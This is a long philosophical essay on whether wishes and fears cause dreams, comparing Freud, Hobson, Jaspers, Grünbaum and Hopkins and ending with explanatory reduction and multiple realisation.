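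Davidson's main positive argument starts from the fact that a person can have a reason for doing something, do it, and yet not do it for that reason. For example, a man poisoning Charles, who is in pain, may want both to spare him the pain and to get him out of the way. Each want makes the poisoning intelligible, and the poisoner may be wrong about which one moved him. If reasons only made actions intelligible, nothing would distinguish the want that moved him from one he merely had. Davidson concluded that the difference is causal, since nobody had offered a good alternative.

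This argument matters even more for dreams. The student may want to pass the exam, to avoid sitting it, to leave college, and to see a friend who lives two hours away by train. With some ingenuity, we could connect any of these wants with her dream, but a want can fit the dream perfectly and still have had no part in producing it.

However, a want can also cause something without being the reason for it. Speaks (2004), in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, discusses Davidson's example of a climber who is holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and knows that loosening his grip would do it. This thought so unnerves him that his hands slip. His want and belief caused him to let go, but he did not let go intentionally. Philosophers therefore add that the reason must cause the action "in the right way", and have found it hard to say what that way is.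 Some suggest that the reason must keep guiding the movement, and others that events must follow the person's plan.

The difficulty is worse with dreams, because a dreamer has no plan. The student's wish to pass might have made her sleep badly, so that she woke in the middle of a dream she would otherwise have forgotten. Her wish would then have helped cause her to tell the dream at breakfast, but it would not explain why she dreamed of a train. Anyone who claims that a wish was the motive for a dream has to show that it influenced what the dream was about.

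### Where wants come from

Some psychologists who want causal explanations think Davidson dismissed the logical connection too quickly. Although Maze was an uncompromising determinist, he rejected theories that explain behaviour by an inner desire for a goal and a belief about how to reach it (*The Meaning of Behaviour*, 1983). Boag follows him in arguing that if we explain why someone seeks a thing by saying that she desires it, we have used the seeking to explain itself. We need to know what produces the desire, and to be able to describe that source without mentioning the behaviour.

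Both find the source in what Freud called drives, which are innate bodily systems such as hunger. Beliefs can't do this work, in Boag's view, because two people can share a belief and only one of them act on it. He uses Freud's account of a hungry baby to show how a drive can give rise to a wish:

1. Hunger agitates the baby, who screams and kicks. This doesn't help, because the hunger continues.
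2. Someone feeds the baby and the hunger stops. The baby's memory of the food becomes linked with the memory of the need.
3. When the need returns, the baby has an impulse to bring back the earlier perception of food. Freud called this impulse a wish.

The explanation begins with a bodily state that we can describe without mentioning food and ends with a desire for food. Freud also thought that drives build up energy and discharge it. Boag drops this idea because there is no evidence for it, and prefers a feedback system, which would work more like a thermostat.

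The charge of circularity seems exaggerated. "She asked for milk because she wanted milk" tells us something, because it rules out that she was copying her brother or practising the word. Maze and Boag are right that it doesn't explain why she wanted milk, and her body's needs may be a good part of the answer.

Drives explain less as wants become more remote from the body. *Active Inference, homeostatic regulation and adaptive behavioural control* gives the example of wanting to go to a fancy restaurant, which has some connection with the drive to eat but can make people search for a restaurant when they are not hungry. The student's wish to pass an exam is further removed, since exam results meet no bodily need. A drive theorist could say that she learned to want good marks because they led to things that satisfied her drives. But then what she learned explains why she cares about exams,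 and the drives explain only why she could learn to care about anything.

### Freud's wishes

Freud thought that a sleeping adult satisfies a need by imagining it satisfied, as a hungry baby tries to do. In *The Interpretation of Dreams* (1900) he argued that only a wish can set the mind to work, so every dream must be driven by one. A need that arises at night threatens to wake the sleeper, but if she dreams that she has satisfied it, and believes the dream, she can go on sleeping. Freud therefore called dreams the guardians of sleep. When he had eaten salty anchovies in the evening, he would dream of drinking water. His daughter Anna, at nineteen months, was sick one morning and had nothing to eat for the rest of the day. That night she called out in her sleep for strawberries, omelette and pudding.

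Anna was only a month older than the girl with the cup, and each child named what she wanted. But Anna was calling out in her sleep, which isn't the same as reporting a dream. If Domhoff is right that children acquire the ability to dream only gradually, wanting can't be enough to produce dreams, because two-year-olds already want things more intensely than most people do.

Most adult dreams do not show anyone getting what she wants. Freud's explanation was that the wishes are disguised. He thought that sleep weakens the forces that keep unacceptable wishes out of consciousness, but that enough of this censorship remains to distort them. His best-known example is one of his own dreams. A colleague, Otto, told him that Freud's patient Irma was "better, but not quite well", and Freud took this as a reproach. That night he dreamed that he examined Irma and found an infection, which Otto had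 probably caused by using a dirty syringe. Freud concluded that he had wished not to be responsible for her condition.

Boag rejects Freud's censor if it is taken literally. It would have to recognise a forbidden wish, know what would offend the dreamer, and think of a harmless substitute, so it would be a second person inside the first. Freud sometimes warned against picturing it as a little man. Boag suggests instead that anxiety prevents people from acknowledging certain wishes, and that other aims take the place of the original ones. This explanation doesn't require a second person inside the dreamer, but it does not show that any particular dream disguises a wish.

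Unpleasant dreams are an obvious objection to the idea that dreams fulfil wishes, and Freud admitted in *Wish-Fulfilment*, a late part of his book, that people would raise it. He answered that a fulfilled wish pleases whoever has it, but a dreamer may reject her own wishes. He compared her to two people joined together, one of whom gets what she wants while the other is horrified. He even thought that dreams of missing a train were consoling. He took departing on a journey to be a common symbol of death, so a dreamer who is afraid of dying is consoled when she does not depart.

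The student did not wake up consoled. Freud could reply that part of her was, but this reply makes the theory hard to test. If a pleasant dream fulfils a wish openly and an unpleasant one fulfils a wish that the dreamer disowns, the dreamer's feelings can never count against the theory. In 1920 Freud accepted an exception for dreams in which people relive a terrifying accident, which he agreed do not fulfil a wish.

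### Hobson on chance and motive

Hobson and McCarley argued in 1977 that because automatic signals from the brainstem set off dreams, the process that starts a dream is "motivationally neutral" and wishes are not needed to explain it. Boag points out that Hobson later conceded much of Freud's point. Hobson wrote that dopamine, a chemical the brain uses in seeking rewards, is active in REM sleep, and that "important motivational goals may be revealed in dreams". He also described dreams as rehearsing instinctive behaviour such as feeding, fighting and fleeing.

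Yet Hobson continued to say that the plot of a dream is random. Boag objects that if it were, every possible content would be equally likely, and dreams would be a jumble. In fact, most dreams are fairly coherent, some themes are far more common than others, and some people have the same dream again and again. Boag adds that random plots would conflict with Hobson's own view that dreams prepare us for waking life.

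The conflict depends on which kind of preparation Hobson had in mind. He argued that a random process checks the contents of memory more thoroughly than a rigid one would. This makes sense, just as it makes sense for a factory inspector to open crates at random. But random selection would be a poor way to rehearse survival skills, because it would not favor the situations that matter most.

A random process can favor some outcomes, as a loaded die does, but Boag's paint shop example assumes that it gives every outcome an equal chance. If recent or alarming memories are easier to excite than others, random signals from the brainstem will revive them more often, and some themes will recur even though no wish selected them. Boag rightly points out that dreams may be unpredictable without being random, because an orderly process can be too complicated to predict. So the patterns in dream topics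 do not refute Hobson, nor does the unpredictability of dreams support him. We still need to know whether people's wants are among the things that make some themes more likely than others.

### Brain damage and dopamine

Mark Solms, a neuropsychologist and psychoanalyst, offered neurological evidence for Freud. In *The Neuropsychology of Dreams* (1997) he reported on 361 neurological patients he had asked about their dreams. More than a hundred said they had stopped dreaming. Many had damage near the junction of the parietal, temporal and occipital lobes, an area that helps people form mental images. But nine had damage deep in the frontal lobes, in white matter that carries fibres from dopamine cells in the midbrain. Surgeons had once cut much the same region in psychiatric patients, in operations called leucotomies. Solms found old reports that 70 to 90% of those patients had lost all or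 nearly all their dreams.

Other evidence points to dopamine. In 1980 Ernest Hartmann and colleagues gave sleepers L-dopa, which the brain turns into dopamine. The sleepers' dreams became more vivid and emotional, although the amount of REM sleep did not change. Lionel Dahan and colleagues reported in 2007 that dopamine cells in rats fire in bursts during REM sleep, much as they do when the rats eat something appetising. Bazan and Detandt (2013), in *On the physiology of jouissance*, propose that the dopamine system could be the physical form of Freud's drive, because it turns a bodily need into a movement that might satisfy that need. Their hypothesis is about drives in general, not dreams.

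There are reasons to be cautious about the lesion evidence. Nine patients is a small sample, and the damaged white matter also carries fibres that release other chemicals, including acetylcholine, which is central to Hobson's theory. People with this kind of damage often become apathetic, so they might still dream but not bother to remember or describe it. The leucotomy patients had severe mental illnesses, and most of the evidence about them comes from what they told their doctors, not from waking them in REM sleep. Dopamine is also involved in movement and in learning what to expect, so its activity during sleep is not specific evidence of wanting.

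Suppose these doubts are unfounded and people cannot dream without a working system for wanting things. That would seriously undermine the claim that dreaming is motivationally neutral. But the student and her flatmate both have such a system, so having one cannot explain why only one of them dreamed of a train. Solms's evidence concerns whether people dream, while Freud also claimed that particular wishes explain what they dream about.

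### What people dream about when they go without

People who have just given up a drug provide a better test of the claim about content, because their wants have changed while much else has stayed the same. Boag cites the frequency of drug dreams during withdrawal as evidence for Freud. In 1991 Peter Hajek and Michelle Belcher reported on 293 smokers who had abstained for one to four weeks. A third had dreamed about smoking, and 97% of those had not had such dreams while they were still smoking. The dreams were more common in those who had abstained longer.

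So going without cigarettes probably makes a difference to what people dream about. But in most of these dreams, people caught themselves smoking and felt panic or guilt. A follower of Freud could say that the dreams fulfilled a wish to smoke and that the distress came from the dreamers' conscience. It is at least as natural to say that they were dreaming about their worry that they would start again. People who stop smoking crave cigarettes and fear giving in at the same time, so we cannot tell from these dreams which one caused them. And two-thirds of the people who had stopped reported no dreams of this kind.

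Large-scale events can also change what many people want and fear at once. In *Individual traits and experiences predict the content of dreams*, Elce, Bontempi and colleagues (2026) collected 1,687 dream reports from 207 adults, who recorded them on waking over two-week periods between 2020 and 2024. They compared the reports from after Italy's COVID-19 lockdown with 351 dreams that 80 other people had recorded in April and May 2020. Three AI language models rated each report on 16 features, such as bizarreness and emotional intensity, and the researchers used the median score. These scores agreed fairly well with human raters' scores, and less closely with the dreamers' own ratings.

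The lockdown dreams contained more limits on what people could do, more social interaction and stronger emotion. Each difference was moderate, at about half a standard deviation. Work came up in 54% of lockdown dreams, compared with 33% in the main sample. In the main sample, references to limits became rarer over the following four years, in both dreams and waking thoughts.

This study was observational, and Elce and colleagues state that it cannot establish causes. They had not registered their analysis plan in advance, which leaves more room for chance findings. The lockdown group was also about nine years younger on average and had a higher proportion of women. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but the two groups could have differed in other ways. Even so, the results strongly suggest that what people dream about is related to what is happening in their lives.

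It is much less clear whether people's wishes shape their dreams. People in a lockdown dreamed of more restrictions, whereas the wish-fulfilment theory might predict dreams of going wherever they liked. But they also dreamed of more social interaction, which lonely people might wish for. References to healthcare did not become significantly more common, although illness was a dominant topic of the time, which is a problem for the rival idea that people dream about their concerns.

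Domhoff defends that rival idea, which researchers call the continuity view. He thinks a dream dramatises the dreamer's ordinary conceptions and concerns, without needing a wish to start it or a disguise to hide it. The student is worried about Thursday, and she dreams that she is late and badly prepared. Freud had noticed the question that leads to this view. He quoted Aristotle's definition of a dream as thinking that continues in sleep, and asked why sleeping thought should produce only wishes when waking thought includes judgements, expectations and intentions. Domhoff thinks sleeping thought isn't limited to wishes.

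The continuity view deals better with unpleasant dreams than Freud's theory does, but it is less precise about why a particular concern turns up on a given night. It also leaves open whether the concern produced the dream. The student's worry about her exam may have produced the scene of being late, or her brain may have assembled that scene for some other reason and it upset her because of the exam. If the worry did produce the dream, it was a motive in the broad sense, even if the dream gave her nothing she wanted.

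To find out, researchers would have to change people's concerns and see whether their dreams changed. They could take several hundred students who had an exam coming up and tell a randomly chosen half that they could retake it. If those students then had fewer dreams of being late than the others, anxiety about failing would be a cause of such dreams. Because this result would be about a type of dream, it would make it more likely, but not certain, that the student's fear had a part in Monday's dream.

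### What the toddler wants

If wants are causes, we should be able to find them in the brain. A neuroscientist could probably describe the girl's want on a single occasion without mentioning milk. Cam notes that we can identify desires by their dates, so "the state that began when she saw the bottom of her cup" might pick this one out. If every desire is also a brain state, it has neurological descriptions too. Any of these descriptions would meet the demand that the cause be described without mentioning the effect. But Cam adds that matching particular neurological descriptions with particular desires would be extremely difficult.

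In thirst, certain brain cells respond when the blood becomes too concentrated, and we can describe them without saying what anyone wants. They help explain why the girl drinks more on a hot day, but not why she would refuse water, or whether she wants to drink a full cup or tip it on the floor. *Ego, drives, and the dynamics of internal objects* (Boag, 2014) argues that an urge without content makes no sense, because an urge is always an urge to do something. So a purely physiological description of thirst can give the source of her want, but not the want itself.

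The neuroscientist could instead look for a state that recurs whenever the girl wants milk, one that tends to begin when there is no milk in the cup, makes her reach for the jug or say "more", and ends when she drinks. This description is causal and doesn't contain the word "want", but it still refers to milk. Replacing "milk" with a chemical formula would not help, because the girl would be just as content with an oat drink she took for milk, and she might push away real milk if someone had coloured it green. The state depends on what she takes to be milk, so the neuroscientist can't recognise it without knowing how things seem to her.

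She may also have said "more" to get her father's attention, since he usually looks up and talks to her when he fills the cup. Either want would make the word intelligible, just as either motive would for the poisoning of Charles, and we can tell which one moved her only by finding the cause. To find out, her father can fill the cup at one meal without looking up from his newspaper, and at another put the paper down and talk to her but pour nothing. If the milk alone keeps her quiet and the talk alone does not, she probably wanted the milk. He can repeat the experiment because she says "more" at nearly every meal, and he can design it only because he has some idea of what she might want.

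## Understanding a person and explaining a brain

The father can guess that his daughter wants milk without experiments. He sees the empty cup and the look on her face, and her asking makes sense to him. The German philosopher Wilhelm Dilthey (1833–1911) thought that this kind of knowledge separates the study of people from the study of nature. "We explain nature, we understand psychic life", he wrote in 1894, as quoted in *The Perks of Understanding and the Case with the Experience of Time* (Gouveia, 2023). The German terms are *Erklären* for explaining and *Verstehen* for understanding.

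Dilthey thought that we know natural objects only from outside. When we see one billiard ball hit another and the second one move, we have to suppose a law that connects the two events. According to the encyclopedia article *Dilthey, Wilhelm (1833–1911)*, psychologists had treated the mind this way too, as separate sensations joined by supposed laws of association. Dilthey objected that our experience comes to us already connected. The student woke up upset about the train, without having to look for a law relating her dream to her distress. Dilthey believed that people are alike enough for us to recreate someone else's experience in imagination and follow its connections from inside. He wrote in 1894, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilhelm Dilthey*, that we explain with the intellect alone but understand with all the powers of the mind working together.

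His rival Heinrich Rickert argued instead that historians study events that happen only once, while natural scientists study events that recur. Gough (2023), in *Understanding understanding in psychiatry*, replies that whether an event can recur depends on how we describe it. Cambodia's coup of 1997 happened once, but there have been many coups. Monday's dream will never recur, but students often dream of being late. A particular bolt of lightning is just as unrepeatable as a particular dream. Dilthey's point about imagination does identify a real difference, since nobody can empathise with an electron. Gough thinks this gives empathy a possible role in psychiatry but does not show that psychiatry needs two separate methods.

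### Jaspers on what we can understand

Karl Jaspers, a psychiatrist and later philosopher, brought Dilthey's contrast into medicine with his *General Psychopathology* (1913). He distinguished two kinds of understanding. Static understanding is grasping what a mental state is like for the person who has it, such as the student's panic on the platform. Genetic understanding, which has nothing to do with genes, is grasping how one mental state arises from another. When a man is attacked and becomes angry, or a lover discovers a betrayal and becomes jealous, we see at once how one led to the other. Jaspers called such links meaningful connections.

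He also distinguished following a person's logic from following her feelings. In the dream, the student saw the train leave and concluded that she had missed it. Anyone can follow that inference without knowing what fear is, but understanding how the thought led to panic takes empathy.

Jaspers thought that explanation depends on repeated observation, whereas a single case can be enough to establish a meaningful connection. Hoerl's *Jaspers on explaining and understanding in psychiatry* discusses Jaspers's example of suicide in autumn. It seems understandable that autumn should drive someone to suicide, but statistically, suicides peak in spring. Jaspers held that this does not refute the connection, because autumn may still have driven a particular person to suicide.

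Jaspers said that when we find a connection intelligible but cannot tell whether it was real in the case before us, we have only an interpretation. Friedrich Nietzsche, for example, had argued that moral demands and religions of redemption grow out of people's awareness of their own weakness. Jaspers found the psychology convincing but still thought that Nietzsche might be wrong about how Christianity actually began.

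Jaspers thought that causal explanation has no limits in principle, while understanding meets limits everywhere. We cannot use empathy to understand how a head injury leads to memory loss, because the injury is not a conscious state. He also thought that nobody could understand certain delusions in schizophrenia, such as a sudden conviction that ordinary events carry a special significance. In his view, the same mental event could be both understood and explained, but understanding it would not help to explain it, nor would explaining it help us understand it. He even allowed that scientists might one day find rules that explain a sequence of thoughts without reference to the meaningful connections between them.

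### Brain mythologies and Freud

Jaspers used this distinction against two groups of opponents. One group was psychiatrists who believed that mental illness was simply illness of the brain, as Wilhelm Griesinger had put it in 1861. Theodor Meynert, one of Griesinger's pupils, would not use the term "mental illnesses" and spoke instead of a clinic for illnesses of the forebrain. The title of Fuchs's *Brain Mythologies* (2014) comes from Jaspers's name for theories that move too quickly from facts about brain tissue to claims about a person's mind.

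Jaspers's main argument concerned localisation. If damage to part of the brain takes away an ability, we have found what he called a centre of disturbance, but we have not shown that the ability is located there. A person also needs working eyes to read, and nobody thinks reading happens in the eyes. He wrote that we never know "the cause of the psychic event, only a cause". He also said that nobody knew of a specific brain process that ran parallel to a specific mental one. That was fair in his day but is less so now, when researchers can fairly often predict from electrical recordings whether a sleeper will report a dream. His warning against mistaking one cause for the whole cause still applies to such findings.

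His other opponent was Freud, whom he accused of mistaking meaningful connections for causal ones. As Jaspers saw it, Freud noticed that a symptom would make sense if the patient had a certain wish, then treated this as knowledge of a causal law that operates outside consciousness. But Jaspers thought understanding stops where consciousness stops, so appealing to unconscious wishes could give at best an "as if" understanding. Freud read dreams of missing a train as consolation for a fear of dying. We can imagine how such a dream might console someone with that fear, but it doesn't follow that the student had it on Monday night.

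Fuchs thinks Jaspers made it easy for brain researchers to dismiss meaningful connections as a surface effect, because his boundary left everything outside consciousness to natural science. Karl Kleist dismissed them this way in 1925, when he predicted that all psychic processes would eventually merge with organic ones.

### Two methods or one scale

Jaspers sometimes wrote as if meaningful connections were not causal at all. Hoerl finds this hard to believe, because Jaspers also said that mental events "emerge" from one another, and it is hard to see what that could mean if the attack did not cause the anger. Hoerl suggests that Jaspers was distinguishing two kinds of causal claim. "Paracetamol gave David a headache" is about one occasion and could be true even if paracetamol hardly ever gives anyone a headache. On Hoerl's reading, explanation establishes general rules, and understanding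 shows how one state of mind came from another on a particular occasion. This fits the autumn example well.

The philosopher John Campbell argues that mental causes don't have to make sense. Like Woodward, he asks only whether intervening on one thing would change the other. Research has linked depression both to humiliation and to serotonin, a chemical messenger in the brain, and Campbell thinks a single causal account can include both. If a hot bedroom made people dream of trains, the heat would be a cause of those dreams, even though nobody could understand the connection through empathy. Hoerl, defending Jaspers, replies that we can understand many connections that aren't strictly rational, and that we have some idea how humiliation leads to depression. Hoerl is right about humiliation, but his reply doesn't rule out causes like the hot bedroom.

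Ghaemi (2021) argues in *The Misunderstanding of Understanding (Verstehen)* that Jaspers misapplied Dilthey's idea, partly because much of Dilthey's work was still unpublished. In Ghaemi's view, explaining and understanding are two ends of one scale. Physicists rely mostly on explanation and historians mostly on understanding, but all scientists need both, because understanding supplies hypotheses to test.

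Mid-twentieth-century psychiatrists tended to class a depression as a reaction to circumstances if it followed something like a divorce, because the depression then seemed understandable. Ghaemi cites a study in which stressful events preceded about 90% of depressive episodes, and says that about 90% of people who go through such events do not become depressed. A psychiatrist can therefore nearly always find an event that makes a patient's depression understandable, whether or not it made her ill, so the explanation still needs to be tested.

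Hoerl's reading stays closer to what Jaspers wrote, because Jaspers denied that the two kinds of knowledge help each other. Ghaemi gives better advice to someone who wants to find out why a patient is depressed or why a student dreamed of a train. Both agree that understanding can be wrong about what happened.

### Dreams as texts

Other philosophers agreed with Jaspers that Freud had misunderstood his own work, but they meant it partly as a defence. They drew on hermeneutics, the theory of interpretation, which began as the study of how to read the Bible. Jürgen Habermas argued in *Knowledge and Human Interests* (1968) that Freud had wrongly taken psychoanalysis for a natural science. The French philosopher Paul Ricoeur wrote that psychologists observe the facts of behaviour, whereas psychoanalysts interpret how a dream image or a symptom is related to the lost object of desire it replaces.

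On this view, a psychoanalyst is like a scholar who tries to recover what the writer of a damaged letter meant, and who judges a reading by how well it makes sense of all the fragments. Habermas added that the patient has to recognise herself in the interpretation. The lack of a laboratory test would be no more of an objection to the interpretation than to a reading of *Hamlet*.

Freud encouraged the comparison by likening dream interpretation to deciphering hieroglyphs. But the student's dream, unlike a letter, has no writer who meant to tell a reader something. Ricoeur also relied at first on the idea that motives are not causes, and later gave it up. Without that idea, we have no reason to exempt an interpretation from causal tests just because it is about motives.

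### Grünbaum's argument

The philosopher of science Adolf Grünbaum attacked both Freud and the people who defended him in this way. Grünbaum, in *The Hermeneutic versus the Scientific Conception of Psychoanalysis*, and in his earlier book *The Foundations of Psychoanalysis* (1984), argues roughly as follows:

1. Freud claimed that unconscious motives cause symptoms, slips and dreams.
2. To show that X is a cause of Y in some class of cases, we have to show that X makes a difference to how often Y occurs there.
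3. A theme that X and Y share does not show this.
4. A patient's agreement or recovery does not show it either, because both may result from suggestion.
5. So Freud's interpretations lack the support they need, and calling them readings of a text does not supply it.

In support of the first premise, Grünbaum distinguishes two uses of "mean". A child's spots mean measles because measles caused them, whereas three rings of a bus's bell mean "the bus is full" because the driver uses them to tell people so. Freud used the word in the first way, since he thought that a symptom's meaning lay in the motives that had produced it. Grünbaum thinks that Ricoeur confused this with the meaning of words.

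The second premise amounts to a comparison of probabilities within the class:

> P(Y | X) ≠ P(Y | not X)

Grünbaum insists that this requirement is the same in medicine, physics and psychology. It does not presuppose a strict law. It is only part of what a causal claim needs, because a difference in frequency may have some other explanation.

He defends the third premise with two dreams. In the first, which he invented, a woman called Agnes visits Fallingwater, a famous house designed by Frank Lloyd Wright. She had never seen a picture of it or heard of it. That night, for the first time in her life, she dreams of a house just like it, down to details of the furnishings. We can conclude that the visit shaped this dream. In the second, a man who sees houses every day dreams of a house. The dream shares a theme with his day, but he also sees houses on days when he does not dream of one afterward,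 so Grünbaum attributes the match to coincidence.

This last step goes too far. The man sees a house every day, so we can't tell whether he would dream of houses less often after a week at sea. But Grünbaum needs only the weaker conclusion that the shared theme is not evidence of a cause. Freud did rely on such themes, as when he traced one woman's piercing pains between the eyebrows to a "piercing" look her grandmother had once given her.

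Freud knew about the objection from suggestion, that a patient who respects her analyst may produce memories and associations that fit what he expects, and then sincerely agree with him. He answered that suggestion could not cure her, because an interpretation resolves her conflicts only if it tallies with something real in her. Grünbaum called this the Tally Argument. It works only if true insight is necessary for recovery. According to *The "Tally Argument" and the Validation of Psychoanalysis*, the classic charge against Freud is that we can explain whatever success his treatment has without mentioning repression or insight. The objection from suggestion is stronger against Habermas's test, since a patient who has absorbed her analyst's expectations will recognise herself more readily in his interpretation.

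Habermas also argued that a patient who becomes aware of an unconscious motive breaks its hold on her, which nobody can do to a law of nature. Grünbaum replied that she has removed the cause but that the causal connection is still there. People who give up smoking lower their risk of cancer without changing the fact that smoking causes it.

### Can a match be evidence?

In *The interpretation of dreams*, Hopkins (2006) defends Freud while accepting that motives are causes. He says they are causes of a special kind, which pass on their content to their effects. If a woman sings the national anthem because she wants to, her desire determines which words and notes she sings, somewhat as the groove in a gramophone record determines the sound. A match between a desire and an action is therefore evidence that the desire produced the action, and each further resemblance makes coincidence less likely.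 Hopkins applies the same reasoning to dreams. Freud dreamed of drinking after he had eaten anchovies, and we naturally conclude that thirst caused the dream.

Hopkins also thinks that Grünbaum's methods are wrong for motives. By one of John Stuart Mill's rules, if A can occur without B, then A does not cause B. Hungry people sometimes don't eat, so by this rule hunger would not cause eating. This objection does not apply to Grünbaum, who asks only whether hunger changes how often people eat, which it obviously does. Hopkins's better objection is that motives rarely stay the same long enough for anyone to collect repeated cases. In ordinary life, we check our idea of someone's motives against other things the person does, and he thinks psychoanalysts do much the same.

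Both philosophers are partly right, and a ratio shows where they meet:

> P(match | the motive shaped the dream) ÷ P(match | it did not)

The further this ratio is above 1, the stronger the match is as evidence for the motive. For Agnes, the ratio is enormous, because someone who had never seen Fallingwater would hardly ever dream of it in such detail. For the man who dreams of a house, it is close to 1. Hopkins is right that a match in content can be evidence of a cause, but we also have to know, as Grünbaum says, how often such matches occur without that cause. Freud's thirst dream meets Grünbaum's requirement too. Freud said he could produce the dream whenever he liked by eating salty food such as anchovies in the evening, so he had a rough comparison with evenings when he didn't.

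Freud's dream about Irma is harder to assess. Hopkins is impressed by how many details fit the wish not to be blamed for her illness. But Freud was the dreamer, the interpreter and the inventor of the theory. He also chose which of his associations to follow, so his interpretation could be the result of self-suggestion.

### The exam, the train and the swimming pool

The student's dream seems to fit her exam well, down to the bag she can't keep in order. Jaspers would say we can understand how fear of failing might turn into such a dream. Ricoeur could say the missed train stands for the exam, and he might accept this reading even if no one ever showed that the exam had produced the dream.

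But her flatmate, who is sitting the same exam, dreamed of a swimming pool, which could be read as a fear of being out of her depth. A lost dog could have stood for lost notes. An interpreter this resourceful can read most dreams as fear of the exam, whether or not the exam influenced them, so the ratio is about 1 and the match is no evidence of influence.

Researchers could get stronger evidence by asking students to write down their worries before they go to sleep and their dreams in the morning. Judges who did not know whose dream was whose would then try to match the dreams with the worries. If they did better than chance, the connections they found would not be just a product of their ingenuity. The students should attend the same college, so that the judges couldn't succeed by recognising a town or a course.

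The student's own opinion is some evidence, but it counts for more if she thinks of the exam while describing the dream, before anyone has mentioned it, than if she agrees when her flatmate says, "It's obviously about Thursday." Researchers could also offer people an interpretation written for someone else's dream. If people accept it as readily as one written for their own, their agreement is poor evidence.

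Neither test shows that the fear produced the dream. Letting half the students retake their exam would be a better test, but only if researchers counted other dreams as well as dreams of being late. If the offer made students remember fewer dreams of every kind, the fear would have affected their sleep or their memory, but we would have no reason to think that the dreams expressed it. If only dreams of being late became rarer, the fear would have influenced what they dreamed about.

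With figures from such an experiment, we could estimate the chance that the fear shaped Monday's dream. Suppose that students dream of being late on 6 nights in 100 when they fear an exam and on 4 nights in 100 when they don't. If the fear never prevents these dreams, 2 of every 6 that occur when students fear an exam would not have happened without it. Without other evidence, the chance that Monday's dream was one of those is then one in three. Details that made her dream more like Agnes's could raise that chance, for example if the clock on the platform showed the time her exam begins, or if the papers falling out of the bag were her revision notes.

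### What is left of the two methods

If reasons can be causes, we can no longer claim that understanding deals with a separate kind of connection that causal tests don't apply to. When we say that the student dreamed of missing a train because she was afraid of failing, we are making a claim about what caused the dream, and we may be wrong. Jaspers had already accepted part of this when he said that a connection can seem obvious without being real.

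There is still a more modest distinction between two ways of finding out about causes, understanding and statistics. We have to see how a missed train resembles a failed exam before we would think to test whether offering people a resit changes how often they dream of trains. Statistics could then show that the fear of failing has an influence, but we would still need understanding to see why it led to that particular dream. Understanding also works better when we can find out that we are wrong. If the father wrongly takes "more" as a request for milk, his daughter pushes the cup away and he learns from it, but someone who misinterprets a dream may never find out.

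Jaspers was probably mistaken that explanation can't help us understand. Kendler and Campbell (2013), in *Expanding the domain of the understandable in psychiatric illness*, discuss an experience he thought was beyond empathy, in which patients feel that someone else is moving their limbs. One theory is that the brain normally keeps a copy of each command it sends to the muscles, and that in these patients the copy goes missing. Kendler and Campbell invite the reader to lift an arm and then let a friend lift it. The second movement feels quite different and gives some idea of what the patients describe. Their example does not depend on the theory being true in detail. Similarly, research on REM sleep can help the flatmate understand why the student never wondered how she had got to the station.

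Finally, people want others to understand them, and a causal explanation does not give them that. Gouveia argues that whether a patient with depression feels understood by her doctor affects their relationship and whether they can carry out a treatment. The student probably told her dream at breakfast for a similar reason. Her flatmate can grasp how frightening it was to watch the train leave, which Jaspers would call static understanding, without knowing whether the exam had anything to do with the dream.

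## Reduction: does a complete brain account make talk of meaning unnecessary?

Suppose neuroscientists recorded everything every cell in the student's brain did on Monday night, and could explain how each event led to the next. Someone might then say that we no longer need her fear, or the train, to explain the dream. Philosophers would call this view reductionist, but they also use the word for two claims that are easier to defend.

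### Three kinds of reductionism

Ontological reductionists hold that everything is physical, so the student's dream consisted entirely of physical events. Methodological reductionists advise researchers to take a system apart and study its smallest parts. Explanatory reductionists hold that explanations from a lower-level science could replace those of a higher-level one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reductionism in Biology* (2008) makes roughly this distinction, though it calls the last kind epistemological. Accepting one of these positions doesn't commit anyone to the others. For example, a traffic jam consists entirely of cars and their drivers, but taking a car apart is a poor way to find out why traffic jams form.

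Even a successful explanatory reduction need not show that fears and wants don't exist. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Reduction* points out, if thoughts are brain states and brain states are real, then thoughts are real too. Similarly, discovering that water is H₂O did not show that water doesn't exist. By contrast, the oxygen theory replaced the theory of phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off, and chemists no longer believe it exists.

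The philosopher Paul Churchland argued in 1981 that beliefs and desires, like phlogiston, may turn out not to exist. He complained that everyday psychology had hardly progressed since the ancient Greeks and could not explain what sleep is for. He was right about sleep, and everyday psychology is not much better at explaining dreams. But it is good at predicting what a toddler with an empty cup will do when she sees the milk jug, and any theory that replaced it would have to predict such things at least as well.

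### Bridge laws

The philosopher Ernest Nagel gave the standard account of explanatory reduction in *The Structure of Science* (1961). In his view, one theory reduces to another if we can deduce its laws from the other's. When the theories use different terms, we also need statements that connect them, which philosophers now call bridge laws. For example, the older theory of heat includes a law about gases:

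> pV = NkT

Here p is the pressure of the gas, V its volume, N the number of molecules, T the temperature and k a constant. The mechanics of colliding molecules gives a similar law, in which E is the average energy of a molecule's motion:

> pV = ⅔NE

Mechanics does not mention temperature, so we can't deduce the first law from the second without a bridge law:

> E = (3/2)kT

If we substitute this for E in the second law, we get the first. Physicists can therefore use what the molecules do to explain why heating a gas in a sealed container raises its pressure.

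To reduce psychology in this way, we would start with generalisations such as "a child who wants something, and believes that saying a word will get it, tends to say the word". We would then need a bridge law for each psychological term, perhaps of the form "a person wants milk if and only if her brain is in state B".

### One want, many brains

In 1967 Hilary Putnam, who later invented Twin Earth, gave a reason to doubt that such laws exist. Octopuses probably feel pain, but their nervous systems are very unlike ours, so no single kind of brain state is likely to be pain in both. Philosophers call this multiple realisation, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that its defenders often compared minds with software, since many kinds of computer can run the same program. In 1974 Jerry Fodor turned the idea into a general argument against explanatory reduction:

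1. To reduce the laws of psychology, we need a bridge law that connects each psychological kind with a physical kind.
2. Many different physical states can realise the same psychological kind.
3. So the physical side of a bridge law would be a long list, such as "state B₁ or B₂ or B₃", and so on.
4. No physical science is likely to treat such a list as a single kind, or to have laws about it.
5. So the laws of psychology probably do not reduce to those of a physical science.

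Fodor accepted that every psychological event is also a physical event. He compared psychology with economics, where people can pay with banknotes, strings of shells or a signature on a cheque. Each payment is a physical event, but physics has no laws about payments.

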